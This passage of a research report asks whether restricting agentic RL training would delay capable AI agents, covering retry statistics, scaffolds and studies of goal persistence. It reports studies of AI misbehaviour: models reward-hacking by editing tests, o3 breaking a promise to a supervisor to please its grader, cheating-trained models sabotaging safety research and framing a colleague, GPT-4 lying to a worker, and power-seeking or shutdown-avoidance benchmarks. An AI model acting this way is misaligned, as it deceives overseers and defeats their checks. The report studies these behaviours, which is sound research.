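Retrying can make up for some of this gap. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Twenty attempts would not necessarily have brought GPT-4's base model to 64%, because a model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, and it gains nothing from retrying. Real models fall between this extreme and an equal chance of success on every task. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects. The model repaired 11.4% of the bugs in one attempt and 31.0% in ten.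 If every bug had had the same 11.4% chance of being repaired in each attempt, ten attempts would have repaired 70%.

Researchers therefore estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average over tasks. They make $n$ attempts at a task, count $c$ successes, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

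With one success in ten attempts, for example, a random five include it half the time, so pass@5 is 50%.

Outside software, for example in market forecasting or negotiation, there is often no test to pick out the successful attempt. A failed attempt may also do damage, such as by deleting a file or sending an email, so the next attempt starts from a worse position.

Longer tasks make retrying less effective. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, and five attempts by the weaker model nearly match one by the stronger. If the task takes 1,000 steps, however, the success rates fall to 0.004% and 37%, and the weaker model needs more than 10,000 attempts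 to match one by the stronger.

Training that makes each step slightly more reliable should matter most on the longest tasks, even though real agents can undo some errors. These are also the tasks on which a restriction would most need to delay capable agents.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

If a base model already produces the right behaviour occasionally, people restricted from agentic training could look for ways to draw it out without training. Several studies have examined how much of a model's ability after RL was already present in the base model, mostly using problems with a single answer.

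Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. For maths they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version.

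Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this, because most of the correct answers that Yue and colleagues checked had sound reasoning behind them. They looked at the hardest problems each model had solved from a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, so RL seemed to be selecting from answers the base model could already write. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

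By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. A full RL ban would still allow this kind of training, called distillation.

The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that a base model has more ability than its first answer shows, but 128 attempts is a lot for an agent. With the token budget METR gave GPT-4, 128 attempts at one task could use 64 million tokens. A way to reach the same ability with fewer tokens would therefore weaken the case that restricting agentic training causes delay.

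Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose such a way. Their method, power sampling, draws answers from the distribution

$$p_{\text{power}}(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha},$$

where $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer $\mathbf{x}$, and $\alpha$ is usually 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

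Power sampling differs from the common method of low-temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each next word to a power without considering where the word leads. Suppose a model starts a proof with approach A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with approach B and then reaches one of three equally likely endings, so each complete B proof has a probability of 20%. With $\alpha=4$, low-temperature sampling picks B 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴. Power sampling applies the exponent to the probability of each complete proof, so it picks A 84% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than three times 0.2⁴.

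Nobody can compute the power distribution over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after RL. On short programming problems, the method scored 57.3% and the RL model scored 53.7%, although the RL training covered only maths. The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

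Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so most of the improvement didn't need the new method. Follow-up results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports almost no benefit on AIME, a harder American school competition. Power sampling gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Base 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% when the model always chose the most probable word. On 90 problems from earlier years, power sampling did slightly worse than that rule. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that never reached an answer.

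Power sampling would also be awkward to use for a whole agent run. It can revise the third line of a proof after seeing the thirtieth, because nobody has acted on the proof yet. If an agent's third command deleted a file, revising that command would mean restoring the computer to its earlier state. Golubev and colleagues mention the same difficulty with methods that search over several possible courses of action for a software agent.

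### Practice with a search tool

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might have added nothing new in their tests because the models never interacted with an environment. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* using PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds when each run may interact with its environment up to $T$ times. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a tool that searches ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. They trained one copy with RL on 200 questions, scoring each answer one if correct and zero otherwise. They trained another copy to imitate expert runs they had constructed for the same questions.

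The test had 100 maths problems without the tool, 100 comparisons and 100 linked questions. For the comparisons, the agent could look up two things independently. For a linked question, such as the nationality of a film's director, it had to find the director's name before it could look up the nationality.

| | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved within 64 attempts | 84 | 89 | 84 |
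| Comparisons solved within 64 attempts | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Linked questions solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Success on linked questions with one attempt | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |

On linked questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt but moved ahead as attempts increased, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do when they have to combine several searches.

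The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The RL model solved five linked questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If RL made no difference and each changed question were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A version saved shortly before the end of training solved 78, one more than the starting model. The net gain on comparisons was also four, so the effect is hard to attribute to linked searches in particular. The starting model could also answer 67 of the linked questions within 64 attempts when limited to one search per run, so many of them didn't require a chain of searches.

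The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger. The RL model solved nine linked questions that the imitating model couldn't, while the imitating model solved one that the RL model couldn't. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitating model also used fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. This is some evidence that a ban on multi-step RL would make agents somewhat less capable, even if developers could still train models to imitate recorded agents. But the imitating model was trained on only 200 scripted examples, and imitation raised the single-attempt score on comparison questions more than RL did.

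Zhai and colleagues also looked at the five linked questions that only the RL model solved. The starting model found the right first paragraph each time but didn't use it to write a useful second search, while the RL model usually copied the connecting name into its next query. Zhai and colleagues say that RL reweighted strategies the starting model already had, which sounds closer to Yue and colleagues' view than their own main conclusion does.

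On long tasks, new abilities are hard to distinguish from improved reliability. A model that correctly carries a name from one search to the next 90% of the time has that ability by ordinary standards, but it will complete twenty such steps in a row only 12% of the time. If RL raises its success rate per step to 99%, it will complete all twenty 82% of the time. Restricting agentic training could therefore delay agents that do long tasks even if it only kept models from becoming more reliable.

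### Software repairs before and after RL

The largest before-and-after difference comes from Golubev and colleagues, who trained their 72-billion-weight model as a software agent. It could run shell commands, search and edit files, and submit a repair. At first, its main problem was that it followed instructions poorly and so produced badly formatted commands. The researchers had it attempt each training task ten times and kept 6,548 runs whose repairs passed the tests. They then trained it on those runs in a single pass, leaving out steps where a badly formatted command had caused an error.

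They then applied multi-step RL. For each bug the agent made ten runs, and a repair scored one if it passed the tests and zero if it didn't, with a deduction for taking too many steps. The algorithm compared each run's score with the average for the ten runs on that bug. In a later stage they doubled the number of steps allowed and removed the bugs that had become easy.

| Training so far | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Ten attempts |
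|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| Imitation of its own successful runs | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| Multi-step RL on shorter runs | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| Multi-step RL on longer runs | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The final agent did better with one attempt than the starting model did with ten, and it led by about 27 points whether both had one attempt or ten. On newer bugs from another benchmark, its lead at ten attempts was 12 to 17 points. The base models in the maths experiments needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so the starting model might also catch up with more attempts. Even then, it would need many long runs for each bug and tests to check them.

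The training tasks were similar to the test tasks, which makes this a favourable case for RL. The comparison also shows how much depends on the wording of a ban. A ban on agentic training would leave a developer with the result in the first row. The second row involves imitating recorded agents, which a ban on multi-step RL would allow if "RL" means only the usual algorithms. But it also counts as RL in the broad sense, because tests scored the model's own attempts and training reinforced the successful ones. When scores are only zero or one, the simplest RL formula does much the same thing, since it ignores failed runs. A regulator would have to decide whether to treat a round of this training as imitation or RL.

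Developers could also get around a ban on multi-step RL by breaking up the work. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified for a model built on Llama 3. Golubev and colleagues point out that this model doesn't learn to act over many steps, because a fixed workflow prepares the problem and the model writes the whole repair in one pass. The ban would permit this kind of training, and the result was slightly higher than the 39.0% from training a full agent. The scores show that a model can reach a similar level on bugs of this size without multi-step RL, but not which method is better, because the two projects used different base models and scaffolds.

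Practice at such separate jobs may also help models work as agents. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained a model within a fixed workflow to find bugs, repair them and check its own work. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that these skills made it efficient to adapt the model into a software agent. If that holds more widely, a ban on multi-step RL would leave much of an agent's skill intact and mainly remove practice in deciding what to do next.

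### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the same base model. V3 is an ordinary chatbot, while R1 had a great deal of RL on problems with checkable answers and reasons at length before it replies. Comparing them is therefore a rough test of how single-answer RL affects a model's performance as an agent. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's was slightly under 33.

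METR found the small difference surprising because R1 had beaten V3 by 30 percentage points on one contest programming test and by 38 on another. R1 led by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are closer to METR's. R1 also did only marginally better than V3 on a set of AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a model.

METR's descriptions of the runs suggest why. R1 could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly on the first try. But it sometimes invented the output of a tool it hadn't called, and it occasionally issued several commands when it was supposed to issue one. It also recovered poorly from its own mistakes and sometimes failed to fix its code over several attempts. Single-answer training does little to teach a model to avoid these failures, since it involves no tool output and no earlier actions to undo. METR speculated that basic post-training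 for agency could improve R1 significantly.

This comparison is limited evidence. METR noticeably improved R1's results on its practice tasks with less than a week's work on the scaffold, so more work might have widened R1's lead over V3. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, was much larger, but the scores can't show whether that came from better reasoning or from some practice with tools.

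R1 and SWE-RL give conflicting evidence about how well single-answer RL prepares models to act as agents, probably because of what the models practised. SWE-RL was trained and tested on software repairs, and the test used a workflow that left the model few decisions. R1 was trained largely on maths and programming problems, and METR then tested it at a command line, where it had to make the decisions itself. So a ban on multi-step RL may cause little delay to systems for jobs that people can divide into fixed stages, and more delay to systems that have to work out the steps themselves.

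### Few clean base models

Repeating METR's GPT-4 comparison with a current model would be difficult. Companies usually offer their leading models only after post-training, and outsiders can't always tell which products share a base model. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because it might have had a different base model, which could have explained any difference in the results.

Open models provide less evidence than one might expect, because researchers often start with an instruction-tuned version. Yue and colleagues used true base models for maths, but their programming tests started from models that had already undergone instruction training or distillation because, they explain, RL on a raw base model tends to be unstable and less effective for such tasks. Zhai and colleagues' "base" model is instruction-tuned, as is one of the three that Karan and Du call base models. Recent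 pretraining text may also contain transcripts of agents.

GPT-4's base model lacked even the instruction training that a ban on agentic training would allow, so its 5% score is probably lower than what models could achieve under such a ban. An instruction-tuned model is closer to what developers could build under the ban, but its training data may have included examples of tool use, which would make its "before" score too high.

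The models in the open studies also had at most 72 billion weights and came from 2025 or earlier. None of these experiments measures the gap between agents with and without agentic training across successive generations of base models, so they don't show whether the gap widens.

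## Does agentic training make models pursue goals more persistently?

A restriction on agentic training might be worthwhile even if it didn't delay capable agents, provided that it kept them from becoming more persistent in pursuing goals. That depends on whether agentic training makes models more persistent as well as more capable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that it does, saying that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites METR's time horizons as evidence, because longer tasks require more initiative. But a model's time horizon can also grow because it makes fewer mistakes or has a better scaffold.

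### Measuring effort apart from ability

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. They test each part of a task separately and combine the results in a simulation.

In the tallest-tower task, the model stacks two blocks, and each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10% of its height. Suppose the model has chosen one block and must decide between an 8 cm and a 9 cm block for the other. If it measures each once, it will pick the shorter one about 20% of the time. If it measures each nine times and averages the results, it will pick the shorter one less than 1% of the time.

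Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. Their program then takes the blocks from an actual tower-building run, adds randomly chosen errors from that record to their true heights, and builds a tower from the two blocks that now seem tallest. The average true height of these towers over 10,000 simulations is the predicted height of the model's tower if it measures as carefully as it can.

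Another task is to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers separately test whether the model can think of the possible arrangements, calculate their heights and choose the best one. In a harder version, the model must also build the towers while the program replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes shows it a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

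Of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to specification almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model, which makes it plausible that training shapes it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what its abilities predicted.

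The ranking can't show whether RL is responsible, because the eight models differ in their base models and in everything done to them afterwards. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which depend most on RL, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies.

The scores also measure only how committed a model is to the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short or finish promptly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. Training could therefore lower a model's score on the block tasks while making it more committed to a goal its developer chose.

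### Staying on a goal under pressure

Long tasks also test whether a model keeps its goal when something pulls it the other way. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit. News stories and emails from staff argued for a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never ordered the model to change course. The drift score is

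$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e),$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the model invests in line with its goal without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. A model that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

When simply told to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding two sentences to the prompt, which called profit their only goal and told them to ignore emissions, reduced drift in all four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. A ban on training would not stop anyone from adding two sentences to a prompt. However, all four models had built-in tool use, so their post-training had probably included some examples of taking actions. A model trained without such examples might have followed the prompt less closely.

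In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the simulation with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, went 30 steps with almost no drift. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted it better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

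The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the standard and reasoning versions of one model. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, Menon and colleagues changed its goal to cutting emissions by rewriting the system prompt (its standing instructions). The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version switched to the new goal. In another goal-change test, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Claude. A developer can offer both versions from the same weights, so these differences may come from reasoning before acting rather than from additional RL.

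The rewritten prompt also shows that "persistent" is ambiguous. Menon and colleagues count a model that keeps pursuing profit as a failure because it ignores its current instructions. Someone worried about losing control of AI would call the same model too persistent. A low drift score therefore shows that a model obeys its prompt, which is reassuring only if the people writing the prompt can still change the goal.

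### Instrumental goals during one model's training

Another sign of goal-directedness is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any objective. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether RL-based language models are more likely to pursue such goals. It is hard to isolate the effect of RL by comparing finished models, because two models that differ in their RL usually differ in their base model as well.

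*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided that problem by running the benchmark on 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its post-training. One of the 76 prompts describes an AI organising a climate conference that learns influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks what the AI would do, including any steps people might not notice. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

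| Point in post-training | Instrumental rate | Prompts out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation of written examples | 25.0% | 19 |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 38.2% | 29 |
| RL, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% | 35 |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 9 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during RL followed by a decline, but most of the rise came from the preference training before RL. The peak is only six prompts higher than the level at the end of preference training, and the versions saved just before and after the peak scored 34% and 38%, so the rise within RL may be noise. The evidence for the decline is stronger. Between the end of imitation and the end of RL, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental responses and three started to, an imbalance that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a version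 with 32 billion weights, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

This is evidence against the idea that RL of any kind makes a model more inclined to seek power. It is weaker evidence about agentic training, because the RL rewarded correct answers to problems such as maths and programming exercises, where gaining resources or avoiding shutdown wouldn't have helped. Alparslan and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the decline. Training on long tasks, where running out of time or losing access to a tool means failure, could have a different effect.

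The measurements are also rough. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of responses at the end of RL, but on only 55% at the peak. The researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it settles on a plan. If RL made OLMo reason for longer, some of the decline could come from unfinished responses.

Even an action that looks instrumental may not serve a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a square on a grid. It fetched the key every time a locked door blocked the way, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs with no door. The model may have picked up the unneeded key because it associated keys with progress, though an observer who saw only those runs might conclude that it was gathering resources.

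Leading commercial models, which have presumably had much more agentic training than OLMo, rarely seek power unprompted. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports such behaviour in 1.82% of tasks on average. Power-seeking was easy to detect when the experimenters explicitly directed the models toward instrumental goals.

### Learning to please the grader

The best evidence that RL changes what a model aims at comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four versions of the model saved during RL training for capability, with no safety training, to find out whether it was trying to do what people intended or what the grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. Both aims normally lead to the same behaviour.

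To separate them, Højmark and colleagues took the earliest and latest of these versions and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

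| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues also tested all four versions for harmless habits, such as whether the model uses single or double quotation marks in its code. For these tests they use the log-odds gap

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2},$$

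where $p_1$ is how often the model shows a habit when it believes the grader favours it, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the grader favours the alternative. Applied to the promise-breaking rates, the formula gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during RL. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed much less. If later versions had simply learned more from the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

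The experiment covered a single RL run, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The earliest version had already had some RL, so the experiment can't show how o3 would have behaved with none. RL also didn't necessarily make o3 break more promises, since the early version broke its promise well over 40% of the time before it saw any documents. The clearer change is in how much o3's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

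Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on programming tasks. Both had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, in this case by editing the tests. On one coding habit, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. They compared each model with its own further-trained copy, so differences between base models can't explain the increase.

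A model that tries to please its grader keeps the same aim from one task to the next, whatever the user asks for. That is closer to what people fear from goal-directed AI than taking more measurements of a block is. Removing RL would remove much of the pressure that produces this behavior. But the tests used short tasks, so they don't show how long a model would keep pursuing a high score despite obstacles.

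### Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its 103 programming problems had deliberately incorrect tests that a correct program would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat.

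They then tested the model in situations unrelated to those problems. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a violation. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an overall measure of misbehaviour, where higher is worse. Models that went through RL without learning to cheat showed no comparable rise in misbehaviour, so RL alone wasn't enough to cause it.

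Learning to cheat did not by itself make the model misbehave more broadly. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had not learned to cheat. This is probably because models learn from text to associate cheating with bad character, and a prompt that excuses the cheating weakens that association. The remedy may not be reliable, however. Jose and Stastny note that a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it.

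Misbehaviour can also spread without RL. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned from demonstrations of minor cheating and then cheated in new ways, sometimes misbehaving more broadly too. A full RL ban would still allow training on such demonstrations, but few developers would want to use them. RL can teach cheating without anyone intending it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high score. A ban would therefore remove a common way for models to learn to cheat by accident.

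### Goals without agentic RL

If models learn to imitate people with goals, they should be able to pursue goals before anyone trains them to act. GPT-4 predates the heavy use of multi-step RL, and OpenAI's report on it gives a well-known example. During a test, GPT-4 needed a human worker's help, reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot, and lied to the worker. It was playing a role set by its prompt, and the lie served the goal. But one short exchange shows only that the model could choose a means to an end, and METR's results for early versions of GPT-4 suggest that they rarely sustained this over a long task.

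Imitation can also give a model a lasting preference. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve one party, such as the grader or the user, and kept the runs in which it did. They had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own aim, then trained a copy to imitate the result. Without being told to, the copy trained to please the grader sided with it over users by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The copy trained to please users was less consistent, and slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. gpt-oss-120b had also already been through plenty of post-training. Still, a developer could use the same procedure under a full RL ban, whereas an agentic-training ban would forbid it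 because it involves imitating recorded agents.

Ordinary text can also shift a model's disposition, though not always as intended. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to stop misbehaviour from spreading. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, but it also misbehaved more on one test, even before any RL. After learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had never seen the documents.

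### What can be traced to RL

These experiments give fairly good evidence that some RL makes models more attentive to what a grader will reward, and that learning to cheat can make them behave worse generally. They give little evidence that RL makes models pursue a goal from the prompt more persistently. Changing a few words in the prompt greatly affects how well a model keeps to its goal, and models can acquire new goals through imitation. A ban on agentic training would therefore probably make models less attentive to how they are scored, but it's doubtful that it would stop them from pursuing the goals people give them.

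Researchers could settle this by training four copies of one base model: one on ordinary written examples, one to imitate recorded agents, one with RL on single answers, and one with RL on long tasks. All four would run in the same scaffold. The researchers would have to measure each copy's skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, because RL would probably improve those too. They could then test how well each copy keeps to a goal over a long task, and whether it accepts a change of goal. Repeating the experiment with larger base models would show whether any difference grows as models improve.

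## How far can scaffolding replace the missing training?

A ban on training would still let developers improve the software around a model. The more of the missing training that software could replace, the less a ban would delay agents. If it could replace all of that training, even the strictest of the three bans would barely delay them.

### One turn of the loop

In the example of the software project whose monthly report crashes, the scaffold first assembles a prompt from the complaint, a list of tools and instructions for calling them. The model continues this text with some reasoning and a command, perhaps one that lists the project's files. The scaffold picks out the command, runs it and adds the output to the prompt. With the file names now in its prompt, the model writes a command to open one. The cycle repeats until the model submits a repair or runs out of tokens.

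After enough steps, the record grows too long for the model to take in at once. The scaffold can then delete the oldest messages or have the model write a summary to replace them, which developers call compaction.

In symbols, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid m(g, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})\big),$$

where $g$ is the goal, each $o$ is the output of the action before it, and $m$ is the rule that turns the record into a prompt. Training changes the weights $\theta$. The designer of a scaffold changes $m$ and the tools that produce the outputs, and can also have the model propose several actions and run only the best one. But unless the designer writes the actions in advance, each of them still has to come from the model.

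### AutoGPT and Voyager

A poor scaffold can apparently waste much of a model's ability. AutoGPT, the to-do-list program from 2023, became popular before it worked well. METR later compared an August 2023 release of AutoGPT with its own very simple agent, using the same model for both, and AutoGPT did noticeably worse. An agent from LangChain, a popular programming library, also did worse, even though METR had added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hang. METR added this code because the LangChain agent performed very poorly without it.

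Voyager, also from 2023, was more successful. It gave GPT-4 text descriptions of the state of play in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, and GPT-4 wrote short programs to control the character. Ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, showed that the different parts of the scaffold mattered. Voyager is a good early example of a scaffold getting useful action from a model with little practice in acting. It also had advantages that an office job rarely offers, since the game supplied a written description of its state and mistakes did little harm.

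### A 2023 forecast about training

The same year, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed online about where better agents would come from. Christiano founded the organisation that METR grew out of, and Habryka runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano thought AI was heading toward systems that imitate the steps of human reasoning and combine them in ways people can follow. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation, which trains a model on the results of whole tasks, would make "at most marginal differences" to how well such systems worked, probably smaller than the difference from RL from human feedback.

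Habryka expected developers to do much more end-to-end training in complicated environments, and expected this to improve performance a great deal. Habryka argued that AutoGPT did not work and that splitting a job among several copies of a model helped with almost no task. Another participant offered Voyager as a counterexample, and argued that because training is expensive, someone would build a passable scaffold for many tasks before anyone trained a model for them. Habryka accepted the example but thought that a company like OpenAI would mostly use RL and add some simpler scaffolding that mattered much less.

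If Christiano's guess had been right, developers could have given up agentic training with little loss or delay. Instead, they largely did what Habryka expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, while the scaffold keeps that reasoning in the record and summarises the record when it gets too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, run the same way. The scaffold can be simple. In February 2026 METR described Codex as a loop that takes one action after another, with a more sophisticated file editor and much more elaborate instructions than METR's plainest scaffold.

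Agentic training more than tripled the repair rate of Golubev and colleagues' software agent. In percentage points, the gain was similar to what METR measured from GPT-4's post-training. The tasks were different, but the comparison gives no reason to think that agentic training matters less than training to follow instructions.

Christiano was more accurate about what agents would look like. He predicted that even after end-to-end RL they would reason largely in words and use tools made for people, such as a command line, and they still do. There are some signs of change, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 kept while playing puzzle games. Astra wrote them in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2", which a person can decode but wouldn't naturally write.

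This history shows that developers preferred agentic training when they could use it, but not how good scaffolds would have become without it. Companies that could train a model to act as an agent had little reason to perfect a scaffold for a model without that training. Christiano argued in 2023 that if companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents built around them, a small further investment in agents could bring large improvements. Under a ban, developers would presumably shift some of their spending from agentic training to scaffolds.

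### Scaffolds measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure what scaffolds and similar techniques are worth. Ten points on one benchmark may represent much more progress than ten points on another, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain,

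$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used to train the model and $C'$ is the computing power that would train a model to the same score without the technique. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 65%, and a model without the scaffold needs eight times the training compute to reach 65%. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 8.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, produced a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS required no further training, but it made each problem about 80 times as expensive to run. Prompting a model to reason step by step produced an estimated gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at ten times the running cost. The team took its data from other researchers' papers and often had only enough to calculate a minimum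 gain.

The gains from scaffolding are large but narrow. Ten times the training compute would improve a model at almost everything, while the figure for LATS was measured on short programming tasks. LATS also needs to be able to submit an attempt, get feedback and try again. METR found it hard to include such methods in its 2024 comparison because its tasks allow only one submission, and many real jobs have the same restriction.

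Compute-equivalent gains also vary greatly by task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that instruction training yields a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. A gain of 10 on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence about how much practice in long tasks a scaffold could replace.

### Different scaffolds around the same model

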